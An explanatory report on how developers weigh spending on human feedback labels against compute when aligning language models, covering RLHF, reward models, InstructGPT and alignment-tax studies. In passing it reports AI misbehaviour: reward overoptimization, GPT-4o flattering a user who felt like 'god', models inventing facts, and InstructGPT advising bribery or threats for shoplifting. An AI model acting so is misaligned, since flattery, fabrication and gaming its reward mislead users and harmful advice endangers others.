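# The marginal value of human feedback data versus compute in building aligned models

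## What is being bought: human feedback, compute and marginal value

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers also want the model to do what they and its users intend, and alignment is the usual word for how far it does so. To build an aligned model, they buy human feedback data and compute. Human feedback data consists of the judgments people supply for training: written example answers, comparisons between answers, ratings and grading criteria. Compute means the arithmetic operations used to train and run a model and, by extension, their cost. A developer with a fixed budget must decide how much of each to buy.

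Only some human feedback is alignment data, meaning data intended to shape a model's conduct and values. One example is when a worker marks the better of two replies to a distressed user. A physicist who writes out solutions to hard problems is instead providing data to teach the model skills. The two kinds overlap, since the better reply is often also the more accurate one.

### From raw text to assistant

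Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. This stage has traditionally taken most of the compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that pretraining the model underlying DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took 2.8 million hours of processor time. The later reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours, about 5% as much. Reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown quickly since.

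After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if writing a quiz. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape the model's behaviour.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict text, but only the answers count towards the training signal. People once wrote most of these answers. According to Lambert, stronger models now write most of them, and do so better than most people could at that scale.

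An example answer shows the model one acceptable reply. A preference comparison, or label, records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, tested when comparisons help. Learning from them clearly beat imitating good examples where answers fall along a scale of quality, as summaries do, but added little where an answer either passes or fails, as code does when tested.

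Nobody can pay a person to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict the judgments. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired contests, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so an unexpected choice changes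 the scores more than an expected one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop runs many thousands of times without anyone reading the output.

The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared, and training too hard against it causes overoptimization, in which the score rises while real quality falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from the starting model. They measure drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become since the start of training and averages it over the answers that the model now writes. The divergence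 is zero if the probabilities have not changed. An answer that has become ten times more likely contributes about 2.3, so a penalty strength of 0.1 lowers its score by 0.23. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model but leaves less room to raise the score.

Two newer sources of training signal do not use a human judge. One is AI feedback, in which a model instead of a person makes the comparisons, usually following written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first documented large-scale use of AI feedback.

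A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running software against its tests. The program typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers use verifiable rewards to train reasoning in mathematics and code.

Both methods let a developer use compute to produce some of what only people could once supply. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, for example, was trained on about a million SFT examples, most of them machine-written, and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short final run with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts.

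### The last dollar

Economists would treat this as a production problem in which alignment quality (Q) is the output, and human feedback (H) and compute (C) are the inputs. The marginal value of an input is the improvement in quality from one more unit, or one more dollar's worth, of that input, with the other held fixed. It usually falls as more of the input is bought. For example, a reward model learns that people dislike rambling answers from its first thousand comparisons, so the hundredth thousand mostly repeat what it has already learned.

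A developer has divided a budget well when the last dollar spent on each input buys the same improvement, which means that the marginal value of a label divided by its price equals the marginal value of a unit of compute divided by its price. If the last dollar spent on labels buys more than the last dollar spent on compute, the developer can raise quality at no extra cost by moving money from compute to labels until the two are equal.

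In a hypothetical example of the rule, a developer has $100,000 to spend on labels and compute. Quality, in points, is 3 times the square root of spending on labels plus 4 times the square root of spending on compute, with both in thousands of dollars. The square roots give both kinds of spending diminishing returns.

| Labels | Compute | Quality | Gain per extra $1,000 on labels | Gain per extra $1,000 on compute |
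|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | 47.4 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| $36,000 | $64,000 | 50.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 49.5 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | 44.7 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The best split is $36,000 and $64,000, where the two gains are equal. An even split scores only half a point lower, so a developer loses much only if the budget is lopsided.

At the best split, compute contributes 32 of the 50 points and labels contribute 18, but the next dollar adds the same amount whichever it is spent on. Total contribution and marginal value are different quantities, and people arguing about human data often confuse them. Comparing a model trained with labels to one trained without them measures the value of the whole batch. That comparison can show that the batch was worth more than it cost, but not whether a developer who already has it should buy another.

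Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's job, as margarine can do butter's, so a fall in the price of one draws money away from the other. Labels and compute are substitutes in the invented formula, because it adds their contributions together and compute alone would still yield 40 points. Halving the price of compute lowers the best spending on labels from $36,000 to about $22,000.

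Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with cars and petrol. If quality were the product of the two square roots instead of their sum, a developer with no labels would get nothing from any amount of compute, and doubling the compute would make each additional label worth 41% more. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative price changes, and it determines whether an input's share of total cost rises or falls as prices change.

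In model training, compute can be either a substitute for human feedback or a complement to it. A machine-made comparison is a direct substitute for a human one. But a long reinforcement learning run against a learned reward needs a good reward model, and if the labels behind that model are poor, extra compute only trains the language model further in the wrong direction.

### Why the two prices move apart

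Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent. He adds that human labour costs stay roughly constant while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

The price of a label follows wages because labeling takes somebody's working time. Reading two long answers carefully takes about as long as it did five years ago, and as models improve, the comparisons still worth buying tend to need a specialist, whose time costs more. The price of a computing operation depends on chip manufacturing, and each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. Better training methods also get more from each operation.

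The quoted price of a label also understates what a useful label costs. Lambert describes a smaller data vendor contract, at around $500,000, that delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the early weeks calibrating, and the buyer can expect to discard more of those batches than of later ones. If a third of the labels are discarded, a label priced at $3 costs $4.50 per usable label. Compute is also wasted on failed and exploratory runs, so its price needs the same correction, but few published comparisons correct for waste in either labels or compute.

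### What the scores record

The arithmetic above did not define "quality". In practice, researchers measure it by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or a judging model prefer one model's answer to another's, or by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. These measures reflect what raters like or what scores well on a test. Alignment in the fuller sense includes behaving honestly and safely where nobody can check, and a model's scores can rise while its alignment in this sense stays the same or gets worse.

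In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for RLHF on chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their hired labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". The labelers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. Pairs of labelers agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Honesty was even harder to measure, because a researcher would have to compare what a model states with what it "believes", and nobody could read the beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether statements are correct, and acknowledged that this captures a small part of the matter.

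Askell and colleagues define an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, and they warn that a model can imitate the replies of a humble, honest-seeming expert without being honest. For example, a model that has learned to sound like a good assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it cannot. Their findings support this concern, because the models scored better on honesty than on any other category tested but plainly made things up when people talked to them.

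Raters can also miss real improvement. Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models of different sizes and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The scores rose steadily from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, commonly used to measure its size), but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the measurement, because the contractors had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. Anyone who took the scores at face value would have wrongly concluded that a bigger model had almost no marginal value.

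The opposite error, rewarding flattery, does more harm. People tend to like agreement and reassurance, so their comparisons can teach a reward model to score flattery highly. Lambert recalls that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o affirmed a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". A label that rewards such a reply has positive marginal value if measured by win rate, but negative marginal value if measured by honesty.

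Researchers also do not agree on a single target for better measurement. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes three concepts that are all called AI alignment, and argues that a realistic intervention can promote one while working against another.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer loses by making a model aligned. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led alignment work at OpenAI, separates a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at some task), a development tax (spending on researchers, labelers and compute) and a delay before release. He says that going from GPT-3 to its aligned version took about nine months, and that later practice cut this to three. Spending on human feedback is a development tax, so the developer dividing the $100,000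 above was deciding how best to pay that tax.

Leike also proposes expressing the performance tax as extra compute. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (His post says 40%, which counts all four answers instead of only the three extra ones.) The conversion is useful because it lets developers compare lost capability with the other things they buy.

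Researchers disagree about whether a performance tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable and cites an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, finds that the size of the loss depends on how researchers train and test models, and recommends measuring safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off.

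The second reading fits the evidence better. Askell and colleagues gave their models a long prompt of example conversations and found that it made small models write worse code, but improved the code of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They cautioned that interventions stronger than a prompt might reduce performance more. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger one. It defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, counted as zero if the score holds or rises. At each training step, the method compares the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. The paper reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

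Sun and colleagues removed a performance tax by taking on a development tax, almost all of it compute. Their method uses one model to write the initial safety examples, another to draft guidelines for each prompt and a third to grade the answers, and it includes reasoning problems throughout the safety training.

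## InstructGPT: a small set of labels against a model 100 times larger

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but followed instructions poorly. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the largest model produced three more writing assignments. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and comparisons and called the result InstructGPT. Their raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

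### Forty contractors and three datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and on how well they handled delicate requests. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

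| Dataset | Training prompts | What people supplied | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt | The model, by supervised fine-tuning |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine model answers | The reward model |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 31,144 | Only the customer's prompt | The model, using the reward model's scores |

The demonstrations took little writing for their number. The contractors' answers averaged 38 tokens, or a sentence or two. The researchers also made several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different sample questions to it.

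The number of comparison labels, and therefore the price and value of each one, depends on whether a label means a ranking or a pair. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,207 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking in one step.

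### What the raters preferred

The labelers judged answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The researchers scored each model by how often its answers beat those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Untuned GPT-3 scored lowest. A prompt with examples of good behaviour raised its score, supervised fine-tuning raised it further, and reinforcement learning raised it most. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the helpful prompt 71% of the time. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

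OpenAI also tuned the largest GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even the model trained only on the 12,725 demonstrations did slightly better than both, so a modest number of examples that matched what customers wanted was more useful than a far larger number that did not. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

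### The compute bill

The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, the two tuning stages used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute was roughly proportional to model size, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model should have needed about 27 petaflop/s-days. Raters preferred the tuned version of this model to the largest GPT-3, although it had used roughly a hundredth of the compute, including tuning.

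These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experiments that preceded the final runs. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the total, including both, was a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. At $10 a prompt, towards the high end of the prices Lambert reports for 2026, the 46,000 prompts with human answers or rankings would cost about $460,000. The experiments can be the larger omission. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most of this spending at the AI companies it examined went to work other than final runs.

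Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at that time, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

### A tax at OpenAI, a bonus at Anthropic

Reinforcement learning made the largest model worse at several standard tests. The scores below come from prompts with a few worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

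| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of a fix for these losses. At each training step, the researchers added an update that raised the model's reward to one that made it better at predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. This recovered most of the losses and barely changed how much labelers liked the answers. It worked less well when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the tuned model 13.1 and the model with the fix only 15.2.

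Multiplying the KL penalty by 100 still left the scores below GPT-3's and sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty measures drift only on answers to customers' prompts, so a model can stay close to the original on those prompts while getting worse at French.

Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time, which implies that about half of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to preserving skills GPT-3 already had. In Leike's terms, OpenAI reduced a performance tax by accepting a development tax in the form of extra compute.

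A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results from Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained reward models on about 140,000 of these comparisons, then used the reward models to tune seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After tuning, models below about 10 billion parameters had lower average scores on seven standard tests. The two largest, at 13 billion and 52 billion, scored higher when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it did. The researchers called this an "alignment bonus". They saw the same pattern in models already specialised in programming,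 where tuning on ordinary conversation made the small ones worse at writing Python and the large ones better.

The bonus was modest, however. For the programming models, putting a couple of code examples in the prompt worked slightly better than the tuning. Bai and colleagues point out that the effect of size may also be partly due to how they collected the data. Nearly all their comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had seen little text like the small models' output.

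OpenAI's results do not fit the idea that the tax disappears as models grow. Without the remedy, RLHF lowered SQuAD scores by 10.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 17.8 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, whereas OpenAI's biggest losses came on tests that compare the model's wording with a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full, chatty sentences can lose points on those tests without losing knowledge. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, and large models improved on it after tuning at Anthropic but got worse at OpenAI without the remedy. The 2022 evidence that developers could make the tax small is good, but the evidence that large models reliably gain is much weaker.

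### From one comparison to a marginal value

The preference result compares the effect of all 46,000 labeled prompts with that of a hundredfold increase in model size. It does not show how the gain varies with the number of labels, because the researchers did not repeat the training with half as many or twice as many. A small fraction of the labels may have produced most of the gain, and the LIMA experiment of 2023 achieved good results with about a thousand examples.

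Bai and colleagues came closer to testing the marginal value of labels. They trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from conversations with their first, weakest assistant. The other drew a third from that assistant, a third from a version that generated several replies and kept the best, and a third from models that had already been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed set. The crowdworkers had probably also improved during the project, which makes the result a little harder to interpret, but it suggests that the value of the next label depends heavily on which answers it compares.

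Some of InstructGPT's advantage was also available without any training. The helpful prompt came from a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without the prompt and 71% against GPT-3 with it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The researchers picked the winning prompt with their reward model, so this improvement also depended partly on the labels. A fair estimate of what the labels added would use the prompted GPT-3 as its baseline.

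The large gains from prompting also indicate that the ability came from pretraining. The largest GPT-3 could already do much of what customers wanted, and tuning made it do so by default. The small model also got its grammar, facts and understanding of requests from pretraining. When a task needs ability that a small model lacks, labels do not supply it, so raters' preference for the small model on everyday requests does not mean it is more capable. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT of about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT did no better than its untuned counterpart, at 35.6%.

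What labelers reward matters too. During training, InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a string of unrelated questions, while the large InstructGPT gave advice that included bribing or threatening an employee. InstructGPT's answer was more dangerous because it followed the user's intention better. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to reward honesty, but they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked with a click.

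Other measures of conduct moved by different amounts, and some did not move at all:

- **Invented facts.** On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.
- **Truthfulness.** On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.
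- **Toxicity.** InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect. Without that request the advantage vanished, and when the prompt asked for offensive text InstructGPT was the more toxic of the two.
- **Social bias.** Two tests showed no significant improvement.

The exception on TruthfulQA is the same small model that beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The pretraining data that the researchers mixed in to reduce the alignment tax seems to have caused it. An automatic scorer rated 55% of the small model's answers true after RLHF alone, but only 30% with the pretraining data, about the same as for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer exaggerated the gains from RLHF, so the real drop was probably smaller. Still, a developer looking only at win rates would have missed it, because the labelers liked both versions about equally.

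### Reinforcement learning's share since 2022

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 1.6% of the compute for pretraining and tuning combined. For DeepSeek R1, in early 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much processor time as pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the compute used across the full development of a family of language models. It found that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million processor hours, or 17% of the total, excluding compute used to generate training data in advance.

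The growth from 1.6% to 17% is partly due to a change in units, since the first figure is a share of operations and the second is a share of hours. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of a chip's capacity than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, InstructGPT's share would be about 3% of the hours, so the increase measured in hours is closer to fivefold than tenfold.

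Most of the new post-training compute does not involve human preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the pipeline with the 17% share, generating answers for verifiable rewards took up most of the reinforcement learning hours. The 1.8% from 2022 is therefore far too low for post-training today, but the 17% does not measure alignment's share, because most of it goes toward improving skill. The labeling business has also shifted toward reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which helped supply InstructGPT's contractors, now works mostly on reinforcement learning that teaches models to complete tasks.

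Reinforcement learning still depends on what pretraining provides. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) split fixed compute budgets between the two stages in varying proportions. For a very small model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. At low budgets, stopping pretraining early left the model too weak for extra reinforcement learning to compensate. In larger models, more reinforcement learning barely changed how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, and sometimes lowered it slightly, so it did little to widen the range of problems those models could solve.

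## How reward-model accuracy grows with labels and with model size

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only one quantity of labels, but it had varied the quantity in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). Paid labelers chose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, and OpenAI trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of these comparisons. A model's accuracy was the share of held-out comparisons in which it scored the labeler's choice higher. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

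### The price of a doubling

Doubling the model's size therefore raised accuracy about as much as 1.6 doublings of the labels (1.8 / 1.1), or roughly tripling them. A developer with 64,000 labels could get about the same gain by doubling the size of the reward model or by buying about 135,000 more labels.

Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour, not per comparison, but at an assumed $1 per label, the extra labels would cost $135,000. Each further point of accuracy also costs more than the last, because accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the number of labels doubles. A developer with 8,000 labels needs about 7,000 more to gain one point, while a developer with 64,000 needs about 56,000 more.

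The cost of the larger model depends on what the developer already owns. The estimates below assume a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. They also use the common rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

| Ways to gain about 1.8 points, starting from 6.7 billion parameters and 64,000 labels | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Triple the labels, at $1 each | $135,000 |
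| Double the model: extra cost of training it on the comparisons | $6 |
| Double the model: pretraining, if no larger model exists yet | $50,000 |
| Double the model: extra reinforcement learning, at most | $23,000 |

The last row assumes that a larger reward model would double the cost of the reinforcement learning run, which took 320 processor-days. This overstates the cost, since the language model would stay the same size. Even so, doubling the size of the reward model is cheaper than buying more labels if a usable label costs more than about 54 cents. On chips a tenth as fast, roughly those of 2020, pretraining would cost about $500,000 and the labels would be cheaper. A developer who has already pretrained a larger model for other reasons would not have to pay for the pretraining or the extra labels.

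This exchange rate is less reliable outside the range the researchers tested. They covered only three doublings of labels, and 200,000 labels is beyond the last. The next doubling might add less, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human. The rate may also differ for other subjects, since about two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships.

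### Larger datasets

Later studies used more data and a wider range of tasks. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to about 200 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, maths and code. To study reward-model data, they took 11,000 maths questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 64 answers to questions it had not seen in training. Performance improved almost linearly with the number of training questions, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to existing ones.

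The returns were poorer at the next stage, when they used more than 200,000 prompts to train a language model against the finished reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on maths and coding tests levelled off early. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that using 20% or 50% of a newly collected set of prompts gave lower performance than using 10%.

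*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on choosing which comparisons to label, cites Hou and colleagues as showing that much more preference data brings insignificant gains. But the prompts in the stage where Hou and colleagues saw this plateau came with no human judgments. The plateau shows how little extra training a fixed reward model could support, so it doesn't measure how much more labels would improve the reward model.

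A larger reward model helped on most tests. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter language model averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training against a reward model of the same size raised this to 52.3, and a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5. The smaller reward model produced better results on AlignBench, which tests general preferences. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had overfitted noise in people's judgments. Larger language models gained less from a given reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the language model grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

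Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, obtained far more comparisons by using votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in place of paid judgments. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers. The effect of more data depended on the test:

- **Spotting flawed answers.** Models of every size steadily improved at rejecting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point.
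- **Spotting correct answers.** On questions with a known answer, the largest model improved across the board, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on only some tests, and the smallest improved on none.
- **Predicting opinions.** More data did not help any model predict the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

Labels and model size were complements on questions with known answers, since the extra votes helped a small model very little. No model seemed to gain much from the extra votes on matters of opinion.

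The researchers also trained reward models on three standard preference datasets, with and without training them on the forum data first. The table shows how often the models chose correctly in three kinds of test: picking the reply preferred by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compare two anonymous chatbots; picking the correct solution to a maths problem; and picking the less harmful of two replies.

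| Training data | Arena, 7B | Arena, 72B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 72B | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 63.3 | 64.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 66.2 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| RLHFlow after 15 million forum pairs | 66.8 | 68.9 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 63.8 | 60.0 |

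Going from 7,000 pairs to 800,000, almost seven doublings, raised accuracy on Arena votes by about three points, or less than half a point per doubling. A tenfold larger model added about two points, or roughly 0.6 per doubling. Both rates are less than half those Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. The comparison is rough because the three datasets differ in source and quality as well as size.

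The largest dataset produced the worst reward models on harmlessness, by about nine points. Accuracy did not fall this way on other safety tests, so the cause may be how this dataset and this test define harm. Still, a reward model can get better at predicting which answer people like while getting worse at identifying which one is harmful.

### Checked labels and quick ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, focused on label quality. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small share under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by running it. Language models then judged other pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples.

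A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the curated data, averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues found, the larger model's size should have given it a lead of more than nine points. The small model was also built on a newer base model, so curation does not explain all of its advantage. The choice of base model made a large difference elsewhere in the project. Training on the same 26 million pairs produced 70.6% accuracy on Arena votes with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 77.3% with a Llama model of the same size.

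Experiments within the project give better evidence that curation helps. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier best. In a test of one round of curation, filtering by language models without human guidance added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3.

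The annotation procedure also mattered. Annotators who followed the full protocol, with access to search engines and AI assistants, improved the reward model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two answers. Because returns diminish, matching the larger gain without the full protocol would take more than eight times as many labels, if it were possible at all. The batches of data had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the labels made without the protocol may have added nothing.

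Stiennon and colleagues had found that discarding labels usually hurt. Labels that their workers gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better to keep, and dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Filtering helps when a dataset contains many bad labels, which probably explains why the Skywork result was different. Much of the public data in the Skywork pool carried unchecked labels from language models, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had trained and monitored their labelers throughout.

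### Why accuracy levels off

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Disagreement on this scale limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose that each comparison has a majority favourite, and that each rater picks it with probability q. The chance that two raters agree is then

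q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose two raters agree on 72% of comparisons, and each rater is equally likely to pick the majority favourite on every comparison. That likelihood is then about 83%, so a reward model that always picked the majority favourite would match a single rater's choice 83% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, 72% agreement means they are unanimous on 44% of comparisons, and the highest possible accuracy falls to 72%.

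The researchers found some evidence for the first case. When they took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 78% in the first case and not at all in the second, so the ceiling for these summaries was probably near 83%. A reward model that matched a single human could therefore still have had around ten points to gain.

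Random mistakes by raters limit how high a reward model's measured accuracy can go, but they do not stop it from learning. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, a design that Leo Gao and colleagues had used at OpenAI in 2022. They trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 simulated labels. Each of these models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and the large model scored the chosen answers.

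The largest improvement a reward model could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. This is because each comparison involves only two answers, so M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the gain by about 12%, and a further increase to a million labels raises it by another 10%.

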